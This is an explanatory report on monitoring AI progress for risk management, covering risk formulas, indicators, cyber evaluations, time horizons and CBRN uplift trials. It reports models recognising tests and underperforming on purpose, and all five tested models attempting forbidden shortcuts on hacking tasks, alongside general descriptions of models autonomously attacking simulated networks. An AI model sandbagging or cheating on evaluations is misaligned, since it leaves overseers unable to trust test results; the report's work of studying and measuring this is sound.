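# Monitoring AI progress for risk management: indicators of threat, vulnerability and consequence

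## Threat, vulnerability and consequence: the quantities to watch

Monitoring AI progress for risk management means tracking how advances in AI change the danger from people who might misuse it, so that a public body can tell when its protections are no longer enough. The body may be a security ministry, a regulator or a national AI institute, as long as it assesses the risk and chooses or recommends measures against it.

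Planners design a measure for a particular level of AI capability, but capability keeps changing. A bank's fraud checks rest on an assumption about how convincing a forged voice can be, and a supplier who screens orders for laboratory materials assumes something about what an untrained buyer could do with them. A new AI model can make such an assumption false even though the checks have not changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, records that within about a year the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. During 2025, several AI companies also added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

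Planners can also prepare for the wrong threat. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives the example of the United Kingdom, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for transmission by people without symptoms, which was the defining feature of COVID-19. The paper concludes that governments can define the response capability they need across many possible crises, but cannot accurately assess and compare the risks. That is a fair argument for emergency teams and stockpiles, which are useful in many crises. It is less helpful to a regulator deciding whether to tighten a rule this year, who needs to know whether the danger has grown and why.

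### The formula and where it comes from

A common way to break the question up is a formula from US terrorism risk analysis:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, gave the three terms a probabilistic meaning in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005). Threat is the probability that someone attacks a particular target in a particular way during a particular period: that someone attacks a city's football stadium with a radiological weapon within a year, for instance. People pose a threat only if they have both the intent and the capability to do damage. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack does damage, given that it takes place. A car bomb may be as likely at a hotel as at a fortified military base, but the hotel is the easier place to do serious harm. (The opposite of vulnerability is robustness, the effort and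 skill that an attacker needs to defeat a defence.) Consequence is the average damage from an attack that succeeds, in deaths, injuries or money. The product is the damage to expect per year:

Risk = P(attack) × P(damage | attack) × E(damage | successful attack)

Here P is a probability, E is an expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". Each kind of damage needs its own calculation, because adding deaths to dollars requires a value judgement.

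For a rare event, such as an attack on one stadium, threat can be measured as a yearly probability. Fraudsters and hackers try many times a year, so for them threat is better measured as the expected number of attempts. Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence still works, as long as the chance of success and the average loss do not depend on the number of attempts.

The three components were in official use by February 2005, when a Congressional Research Service report to the US Congress described risk assessment as the integration of threat, vulnerability and consequence information. *The Department of Homeland Security’s Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007), from the same research service, describes how the department's method for distributing anti-terrorism grants to states and cities changed. Up to fiscal year 2003, federal officials in effect equated risk with population. For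 2004 and 2005 they added scores for threat, critical infrastructure and population density, and from 2006 they multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. Multiplying gives a town that nobody wants to attack a risk of zero, whereas adding can still give it a high score because of its infrastructure.

In 2007 the department had trouble telling the vulnerability of one state or city from that of another, and in effect it set the vulnerability term to one everywhere. An estimate built that way cannot reflect changes in how well defences hold. A body that applied the formula to AI with plentiful data on models, but none on the defences they might defeat, would have the same problem. A National Academies committee that reviewed the department's methods in 2010 still found the framework generally appropriate for decomposing risk and organising information.

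*Converging Risks*, published in May 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, applies the formula to AI. Its central point is that AI can affect all three terms at once by expanding what hostile actors can do, adding complex and opaque software for them to exploit, and speeding up events so that responders have less time to limit the damage. The formula is a heuristic, since attackers adapt to defences and the terms therefore change together. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised it in 2008 partly for this reason.

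Separating risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence helps match measures to causes. According to RAND, intelligence work and the pursuit of attackers reduce threat, detection and hardened targets reduce vulnerability, and emergency preparedness reduces consequence. The Federation of American Scientists uses polio to show that reducing vulnerability can greatly lower the overall risk even when the threat remains: the virus still exists, but vaccination left very few people susceptible.

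### A worked example

In this invented example, criminals try to break into a group of companies 20 times a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $10m. AI tools then double the number of attempts and raise the success rate to 8%. Later the companies adopt a defence that halves the success rate.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected successes per year | Expected loss per year |
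|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 20 | 5% | 1 | $10m |
| With AI tools | 40 | 8% | 3.2 | $32m |
| With AI tools and the new defence | 40 | 4% | 1.6 | $16m |

Neither a doubling in one column nor a rise of three percentage points in another looks alarming alone, but together they more than triple the loss. The last row is the most likely to mislead. Each attempt is less likely to succeed than at the start, but the expected loss is 60% higher because there are twice as many attempts. A body that watched only the success rate would wrongly conclude that the companies were safer than before. To bring the loss back to $10m, the defence would have to cut the success rate to 2.5%.

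The example also shows that counting past harm is a poor way to detect a change in risk. If the attacks are independent, then even after the risk has tripled, about one year in six will bring no more than one successful attack, which is what the body was used to. Attempts give a much clearer signal. If they average 20 a year, chance alone will seldom push the total above 30, so a total of 40 would stand out. But counting attempts only works if the companies notice and report the ones that fail.

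### Indicators, thresholds and responses

Nobody can observe threat, vulnerability or consequence directly, so a monitoring body relies on measurable indicators of them. RAND judged threat the most uncertain of the three in terrorism, because it depends on the goals, motives and capabilities of people who hide them. Engineers can study vulnerability with methods already used for spacecraft and nuclear reactors. Consequences depend partly on circumstance. For example, a chemical spray on a crowded beach does far less harm on a hot, dry day when the wind is blowing out to sea. AI makes threat somewhat easier to assess, because part of an attacker's capability now comes from a model that evaluators can test, although intent is as hard to observe as before.

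Leading indicators, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, change before harm occurs, while lagging indicators, such as insurance payments after break-ins, change only afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments tie labour-market policy to observed job losses and wage changes rather than to speculative forecasts of capability, but notes that very rapid automation could cause losses too suddenly for retraining to help. Waiting for observed effects is reasonable when harm builds up slowly and a government can repair it, but not when an attack might kill thousands of people. Most of the indicators worth having for such an attack are leading ones.

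An indicator becomes useful for decisions once the body attaches values to it. Suppose the body in the example regards an expected loss of $30m a year as unacceptable without new measures. This is its danger level. If the new defence takes a year to install, the body needs a lead time of at least a year between the warning and the moment the defence must be working. If the expected loss can triple within a year, the body has to order the defence when the loss reaches about $10m, which is the alert threshold. When the expected loss can rise this fast, the alert is hard to defend politically because it comes while losses still look normal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a government-led AI project, where staff should have to report a capability well before the risk from it becomes unacceptable.

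The response is what the body has decided to do when the indicator crosses the threshold, such as inspect, restrict access to a model or require a stronger defence. Without a planned response, measurement turns into what the Federation of American Scientists calls "dashboard theater". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), written for AI developers, also recommends indicators that show whether the response is working. It pairs "key risk indicators", such as a model's capabilities or the growing use of AI in cybercrime, with "key control indicators", which set a measurable target for the safeguards. In the worked example, the number of attempts would be a key risk indicator and the success rate under the new defence would be a key control indicator.

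### What makes an indicator usable

An indicator that ranks risks well may still fail to track changes in them. RAND compared ways of estimating how terrorism risk divides among US cities. Population alone did little better than assigning the shares at random. Population weighted by density came fairly close to a detailed model of attack scenarios and was much easier to calculate. But a city's density stays the same when intelligence officers learn that a terrorist group has acquired a new weapon, so the density-weighted indicator could guide long-term spending without giving any warning of new threats.

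The link between an indicator and the risk can also weaken over time. Some regulators use the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of its capability. Developers have since learned to improve models by giving them more computation at the time of use, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may undermine thresholds based on training computation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers have a way to replace the metric as well as update the threshold's value.

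Replacing an indicator has a drawback, because an indicator is most informative when the body can measure it repeatedly in the same way. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguishes measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something at one moment, from monitoring, which continues the measurement over time. It uses facial recognition as an example. A 2018 project called Gender Shades audited several companies' systems once and found that accuracy varied with gender and skin type. The following year, the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark want governments to turn such audits into a continuous stream of results. A series also allows comparisons that a single result does not, such as whether offensive uses of AI in computer security are developing faster than defensive ones. Every change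 of method interrupts the series, so a body that adopts a new metric does well to keep using the old one alongside it for a while. A change is sometimes unavoidable, because a test no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the maximum.

Indicators can also be gamed. Companies have a commercial interest in how their models score, and Whittlestone and Clark predict that if governments do not build their own monitoring, private firms will fund schemes that suit narrow commercial interests. They want governments to set the objectives and keep the core data and tools in public hands, even where contractors do the measuring. Public ownership does not prevent a newer form of gaming, in which the model under test affects the result. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed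 below their ability during evaluation. A low score on a dangerous skill is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

These requirements conflict. Money lost to attackers is a close measure of harm and fairly hard to fake, but the figures come late. Tests give results early and are easy to repeat, but several uncertain steps separate their scores from any harm. A body monitoring AI risk therefore needs indicators at more than one point between the model and the damage.

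### The evidence dilemma

Even with good indicators, governments face a problem of timing, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, and major legislation typically takes years.

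Evidence arrives late partly because some faults appear only in use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Companies also keep much of what they know about their models private, so outsiders often start gathering evidence late.

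Whittlestone and Clark were fairly optimistic about this in 2021. Researchers had worked on the technologies then causing trouble, such as AI-edited video, for well over a decade, so governments could have followed them long before companies deployed them widely. The argument still holds for broad trends, but it is weaker for a particular dangerous skill, which may appear in a new model with little notice. In that case the body has to act on partial evidence, and how much it requires depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accepts this and ranks risks by urgency and potential consequences, without numerical thresholds. It expects governments to review the ranking regularly as capabilities and evidence change.

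Early evidence can also easily lead analysts to overestimate or underestimate AI progress. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a jump in a benchmark score may not mean reliable performance in real use, and that a failed deployment does not show that the underlying capability has stopped growing.

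## What tests of AI systems show about attack capability

The simplest test of what an AI model could do for an attacker is a set of exam questions. The most realistic test of hacking is a simulated company network that the model has to break into without help. Realistic tests cost more to build and run, so evaluators have fewer of them and repeat them less often.

### Question sets

A question set consists of written questions and an answer key. Easy questions ask for facts, while harder ones might describe a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and ask what to change. The score is the share of answers that match the key. Evaluators often give the same questions to specialists, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing whether people with a doctorate in the field average 40% or 80%. Guessing can also raise scores on multiple-choice questions. A model that scores 40%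 on questions with four options may know only 20% of the answers, since guessing at the remaining 80% would add about 20 percentage points.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. It published its first public account of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. According to the report, models were rapidly overtaking experts, and performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A summary by the trade association techUK puts the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology well beyond PhD level.

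Such a score means that the model has the knowledge and can apply it on paper, but growing a virus also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Once models outscore the specialists, a monitoring body learns little more about the danger from further increases. Evaluators can test hacking more realistically by letting the model attack computers set aside for the purpose. They cannot safely do the same with a biological attack, so the next step is a trial in which people attempt laboratory work with and without AI.

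### Isolated hacking tasks

In a typical hacking task, evaluators give the model tools, a limit on computation and a target system in a sealed environment. The system contains a hidden string of characters, called a flag, which the model should be able to reach only by exploiting a weakness. A program checks whether the model has submitted the right string. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, or sometimes the share of tasks that the model solves at least once.

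The UK institute has 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks in April 2026, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports.

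These tasks measure separate skills, and they are easier than real-world work because the evaluator guarantees that there is a weakness to find. The security company Irregular also runs tests without that guarantee in its FrontierCyber suite, where the model gets a goal and a piece of current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which came out of work with OpenAI, compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on three suites.

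| Suite and category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real software and hardware: medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real software and hardware: hard | 17% | 39% |
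| Real software and hardware: elite | 0% | 0% |

The size of the improvement varies widely from row to row. GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum on two kinds of isolated task, which left its successor little room to improve. On real products, the number of solved challenges rose from 34 to 86 out of 226. Evasion, the skill of getting past security measures, hardly changed. A defender who relies on detecting intruders could not see this from an average over all the rows.

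Irregular assigned the difficulty tiers by predicting how hard each challenge would be, but its predictions did not match the results for two models. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges. An alert that goes off when a model first solves a "hard" task would therefore depend on a human guess about which tasks are difficult for models.

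In FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, which are weaknesses that a product's maker does not yet know about. Tests that use only planted flaws cannot provide this evidence. One of the zero-days, in a widely used database system, lets an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another is in a web browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains malicious code, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.

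### How evaluators estimate a time horizon

Percentages from different test sets are hard to compare, and none can rise above 100. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

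METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours this is two hours, not two and a half, so one slow person has less effect.) Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is:

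P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which that probability is 50%.

Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The model succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. This is roughly why METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require a great many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

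Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if attempts at the same task were independent. With independent attempts, a 20% success rate would give an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, so repetition helps only with the rest.

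The horizon describes how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The human times come from people new to the problem, like a freelancer on the first day of a job. An employee who knows the system would often need less time.

### The trend in time horizons

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The METR researchers estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. Calculating the rate from the two end points gives a slower doubling time of about 4.2 months, but the end points come from different sets of tasks.

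The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed much more. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. The reanalysis had no data to check this.

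A monitoring body can therefore rely more on a plan based on the growth rate than on a rule such as "act when the horizon reaches 40 hours", because the growth rate is less uncertain than the horizon itself. But that rate applies to software tasks, and monitoring the risk of hacking requires a horizon for hacking tasks.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates the time horizons of AI models on cyber tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, given at most 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Task length is based on how long human experts take, which the institute timed for over a third of the tasks and took from expert estimates for the others. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon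 was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

The revision of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 matters for planning because it raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it does not depend on one unusual result. It is also close to the 4.2 months that the institute calculated from METR's software results at the same 80% level. The two organisations use different tasks, so their agreement is better evidence than either series alone.

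### Simulated networks

A model that has the separate skills needed for an attack may still be unable to combine them. To test whether it can, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model has to carry out an attack over many steps. They give the model a goal and, in the institute's first two ranges, initial access to the network. They then count how many steps it completes and how often it completes the whole attack.

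An attack that stops at step 22 of 32 may do little damage, so the number of complete runs is a closer measure of harm. The average number of steps completed is the better leading indicator because it starts to rise before any model finishes the whole attack.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study from the UK institute, describes the two ranges and covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range is a 32-step attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", and the other is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack, in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute then tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the newer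 version also completed the industrial range in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. A body that tests each model only once, at release, can miss such changes.

Those networks were small and undefended. The institute has since built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber security agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The institute had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to hack.

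Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computation. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The results are strong evidence that the model is reliable in that setting, since they imply a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a network where staff investigate alarms.

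Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading closed models. The AI Security Institute found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap holds, testing a closed model without safeguards gives a rough preview of what attackers will be able to run on their own machines within months.

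### Tests that become too easy

Models can quickly reach the top of a test's scale, as they did on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its most difficult tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, which means it can no longer show whether the next model is much stronger.

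Time horizons have the same problem. When a model solves nearly all the long tasks, there is little evidence about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using.

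Evaluators can add harder tasks, but new models may soon complete those too. METR (2026) found that the latest models failed few tasks even in its enlarged task set. The tasks behind the November 2026 figures are a further attempt to raise the level of capability that the tests can measure. Timing a person on a long task also takes days, so the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

The UK institute instead kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, models solved so many tasks that it could not calculate a horizon. The cap keeps results comparable from one model to the next but understates what each can do. Even so, only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A cap can keep a series of tests useful for longer, but a testing body still needs harder tests ready before the old ones become too easy.

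### Tests that miss what matters in the field

The Federation of American Scientists calls for "construct-valid" benchmarks, meaning tests that measure the ability they are supposed to measure. For attack capability, that ability is success against real targets. Models that score well on tests do not always do well at real work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

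METR found a similar weakness on tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Ramez Naam (2026) compared task lengths that OpenAI and Google had published from work inside the two companies with the horizons that one would infer from METR's chart for models of the same strength. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's task lengths and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred horizons are converted from a general capability index, not measured directly, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The gap is still far too large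 to ignore for anyone who would read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of an employee's work.

This is more reassuring for some kinds of attack than for others. Hacking resembles the tasks that models do well in that an intruder can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked. Feedback in biological work is slower and less certain. Field results also suggest that models have real hacking ability. In one exercise, the AI Security Institute had several models look for weaknesses, and one found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. The search cost under £150 in tokens. The institute's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review was unlikely to find it. The skills involved were close to those that the ranges test.

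The remedy is to make tests more like real conditions, as FrontierCyber does by using real products. The UK institute plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would address the largest difference between Zero Energy and a well-run company. Tests on real systems are less repeatable, because vendors fix the flaws the models find.

### Results that depend on tools and budget

A model's score depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and on how much computation it may use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance on the ranges by roughly the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the paper reports no plateau. In a smaller example, GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest hacking tasks under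 the UK institute's cap but solved it on every attempt without the cap.

A low token budget or a poorly designed scaffold can make a model look safer than it is. METR tries to avoid this by first using a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model and fix accidental failures. It then tests the model on a separate, larger set and checks whether the token budget was sufficient. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

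The right budget for a test depends on the attacker it is meant to represent. A criminal may stop at a few hundred dollars, while a state can spend millions. Evaluators can publish results at several budgets, as the UK institute does for its 32-step range, so that a monitoring body can use the result for the attacker it is concerned about.

It can also track the cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $60 and succeeds 30% of the time, a success costs $200 on average, provided the attacker can repeat the attempt as often as needed. This cost can fall while the success rate stays the same, so the success rate alone would not show the change. Irregular calculated that, at equal prices per token, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on real software cost substantially less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

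### Models that recognise tests or break their rules

Bengio and colleagues raised the problem that a model may recognise a test and perform below its ability. Evaluators cannot detect this from the score alone, so they make tests look more like ordinary work and read records of how the model did the task. Both are harder with a more capable model, so a monitoring body should give less weight to reassuring results from models that show signs of recognising the test.

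Rule-breaking can instead raise a score. The UK institute tested five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules and an intended solution. All five tried shortcuts or actions that the rules forbade, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If a shortcut works, the model obtains the flag and the program records a success, although the model has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure. It may have shown a different skill, since finding an unintended way into a system is a large part of hacking.

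METR checks for this after every evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. A body that receives only a final percentage from a developer should ask whether anyone has checked the runs in this way.

### Training towards the score

Developers choose what to train their models for, and they have an incentive to target well-known tests. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had accelerated and found them in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on both subjects, where a program can check answers automatically and so reward the model during training. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML, a test whose set-up had not been a focus of recent training, but it had too little earlier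 data on that test to be confident.

A rise of this kind can have two causes. The model's training data may have included the test questions, or very similar ones, in which case the score exaggerates its ability. Or the developer may have trained it broadly in the skill, in which case the ability is real but may not extend to other work. The second case is still a real warning for a security body, because a model trained intensively on programming may well become better at finding flaws in programs, even if it remains poor at judging research ideas.

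Keeping test tasks secret helps prevent developers from training models on them. METR has private tasks, and when it runs them on open models, it uses only providers that retain no data. Secrecy also makes the results harder for outsiders to check, so a monitoring body benefits from having both public and private tests. If a model does far better on the public tests than on private ones of similar difficulty, its developer may have trained it to score well on the public tests.

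### What a high score and a low score permit one to conclude

A high score shows that a model can do the task under the test's conditions, if reviewers have ruled out forbidden shortcuts. The Zero Energy result indicates that someone with an equally strong model and no safeguards could take over a moderately secured, unmonitored network for a small sum. It does not show that the public version would comply with such a request, that a vigilant security team would fail to stop the attack, or that anyone intends to try. The result was still enough for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to call for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

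High scores can also make a dangerous capability harder to rule out, even when they do not prove that a model has it. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary results were so strong that it "cannot rule out" this level. That is weaker than saying that the model had reached it, and the caution fits the evidence. Irregular saw no successful attack by the model on a fully hardened target, and success on weaker targets does not show whether it could succeed against hardened ones.

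A low score supports weaker conclusions than a high one, because it shows only that one model failed with a particular set of tools, a particular budget and a limited number of attempts. The failure is stronger evidence if the evaluators gave the model ample tools, budget and attempts, and if the records show that it made a serious effort and got stuck. Even then, the result applies only to that model. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but a body that concluded from this that AI systems could not solve it would have been wrong as soon as GPT-6 Astra existed.

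Tests with few attempts can miss a capability that a model has. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1% at the same confidence level, evaluators would have to see about 300 failures in a row, and they seldom have the time or money for that when each run takes hours.

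## How much AI adds to what attackers can do

A model that can break into a test network becomes a threat only when someone who wants to attack has access to it and does better with it than without it. These conditions can change separately. For example, a new model might help novices a great deal but stay behind its developer's access controls, and a year later an equally capable model might be free to download. Testing the models alone would give the same score both times, so a monitoring body also needs indicators of attackers' intent, their access to models and how much the models help them (uplift).

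### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available to them. To measure it, researchers randomly choose which participants get an AI model, then give everyone the same task or a safe substitute for it. People who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or motivated, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except access to the model. A difference in their results is therefore evidence of what the model added.

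Researchers can express the result as a difference or a ratio:

Difference = P(success | AI) − P(success | other tools)

Ratio = P(success | AI) / P(success | other tools)

If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 4%, the rate quadruples but rises by only three percentage points. A body monitoring AI risk needs both the ratio and the difference, because nearly everyone may still fail even when the ratio is large.

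The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Most trials allow internet search but no AI, so they measure what AI adds to information that anyone can find. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. That comparison suits a company deciding whether its own release would increase the risk, but a government that saw only such comparisons could miss a large increase that built up over many releases. If each new model raised attackers' success rate by a tenth over the model before it, no single release would look serious, but ten releases would multiply the rate by 2.6.

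*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary label for studies because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity to be estimated or the direction of the effect. A claim that a model "gives no uplift" is hard to interpret without knowing who took part in the study, what the comparison group used and what counted as success.

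### A large trial of attack planning

The largest trial so far covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights ran with a pre-release model. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, of whom 527 each wrote a usable plan for an attack in a fictional scenario, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

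One group planned with internet search only, another had the model from the start, and a third planned with internet search on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second day. The researchers could therefore test whether AI helps people write better plans from scratch and whether it improves a plan that already exists.

Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones came from people with AI. Staff had already removed remarks that gave this away. At least two technical experts and two specialists in how attackers operate graded each plan, and the researchers called in another expert when the scores differed too much. Blind grading matters because an expert who expects AI to help may see more merit in a plan that AI helped to write.

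Before the trial, the researchers defined uplift as "material" if, on at least one measure, the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, since a trial that makes many of them will find some differences by chance. With 20 comparisons, for example, each would have to be significant at the 0.25% level instead of the usual 5%. Only the radiological domain showed material uplift.

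| Domain | Material uplift | AI-assisted plans with instructions rated expert-level | Experts' average estimate that the plan would succeed in delivery | Share of comparable past plots that got that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

In the nuclear row, "delivery" means obtaining and smuggling material, not using a weapon. The chemical row shows why a body should not infer uplift from the quality of a model's answers. Experts rated the instructions as expert-level in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans, slightly more often than in the radiological ones, yet the chemical plans did not improve enough to count as uplift. The model may have repeated what people could already find, or people may have been unable to use its answers.

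The last two columns are weaker evidence. Gupta and colleagues used past plots to set the threshold at which AI-assisted plans would count as reliable. Few radiological plots had succeeded, so the threshold for radiological plans was the lowest. An estimate of 23% would have been below the chemical and biological thresholds. The estimates also come from experts reading a plan, whereas the historical shares come from attempts to carry one out. This test includes no comparison with plans written without AI.

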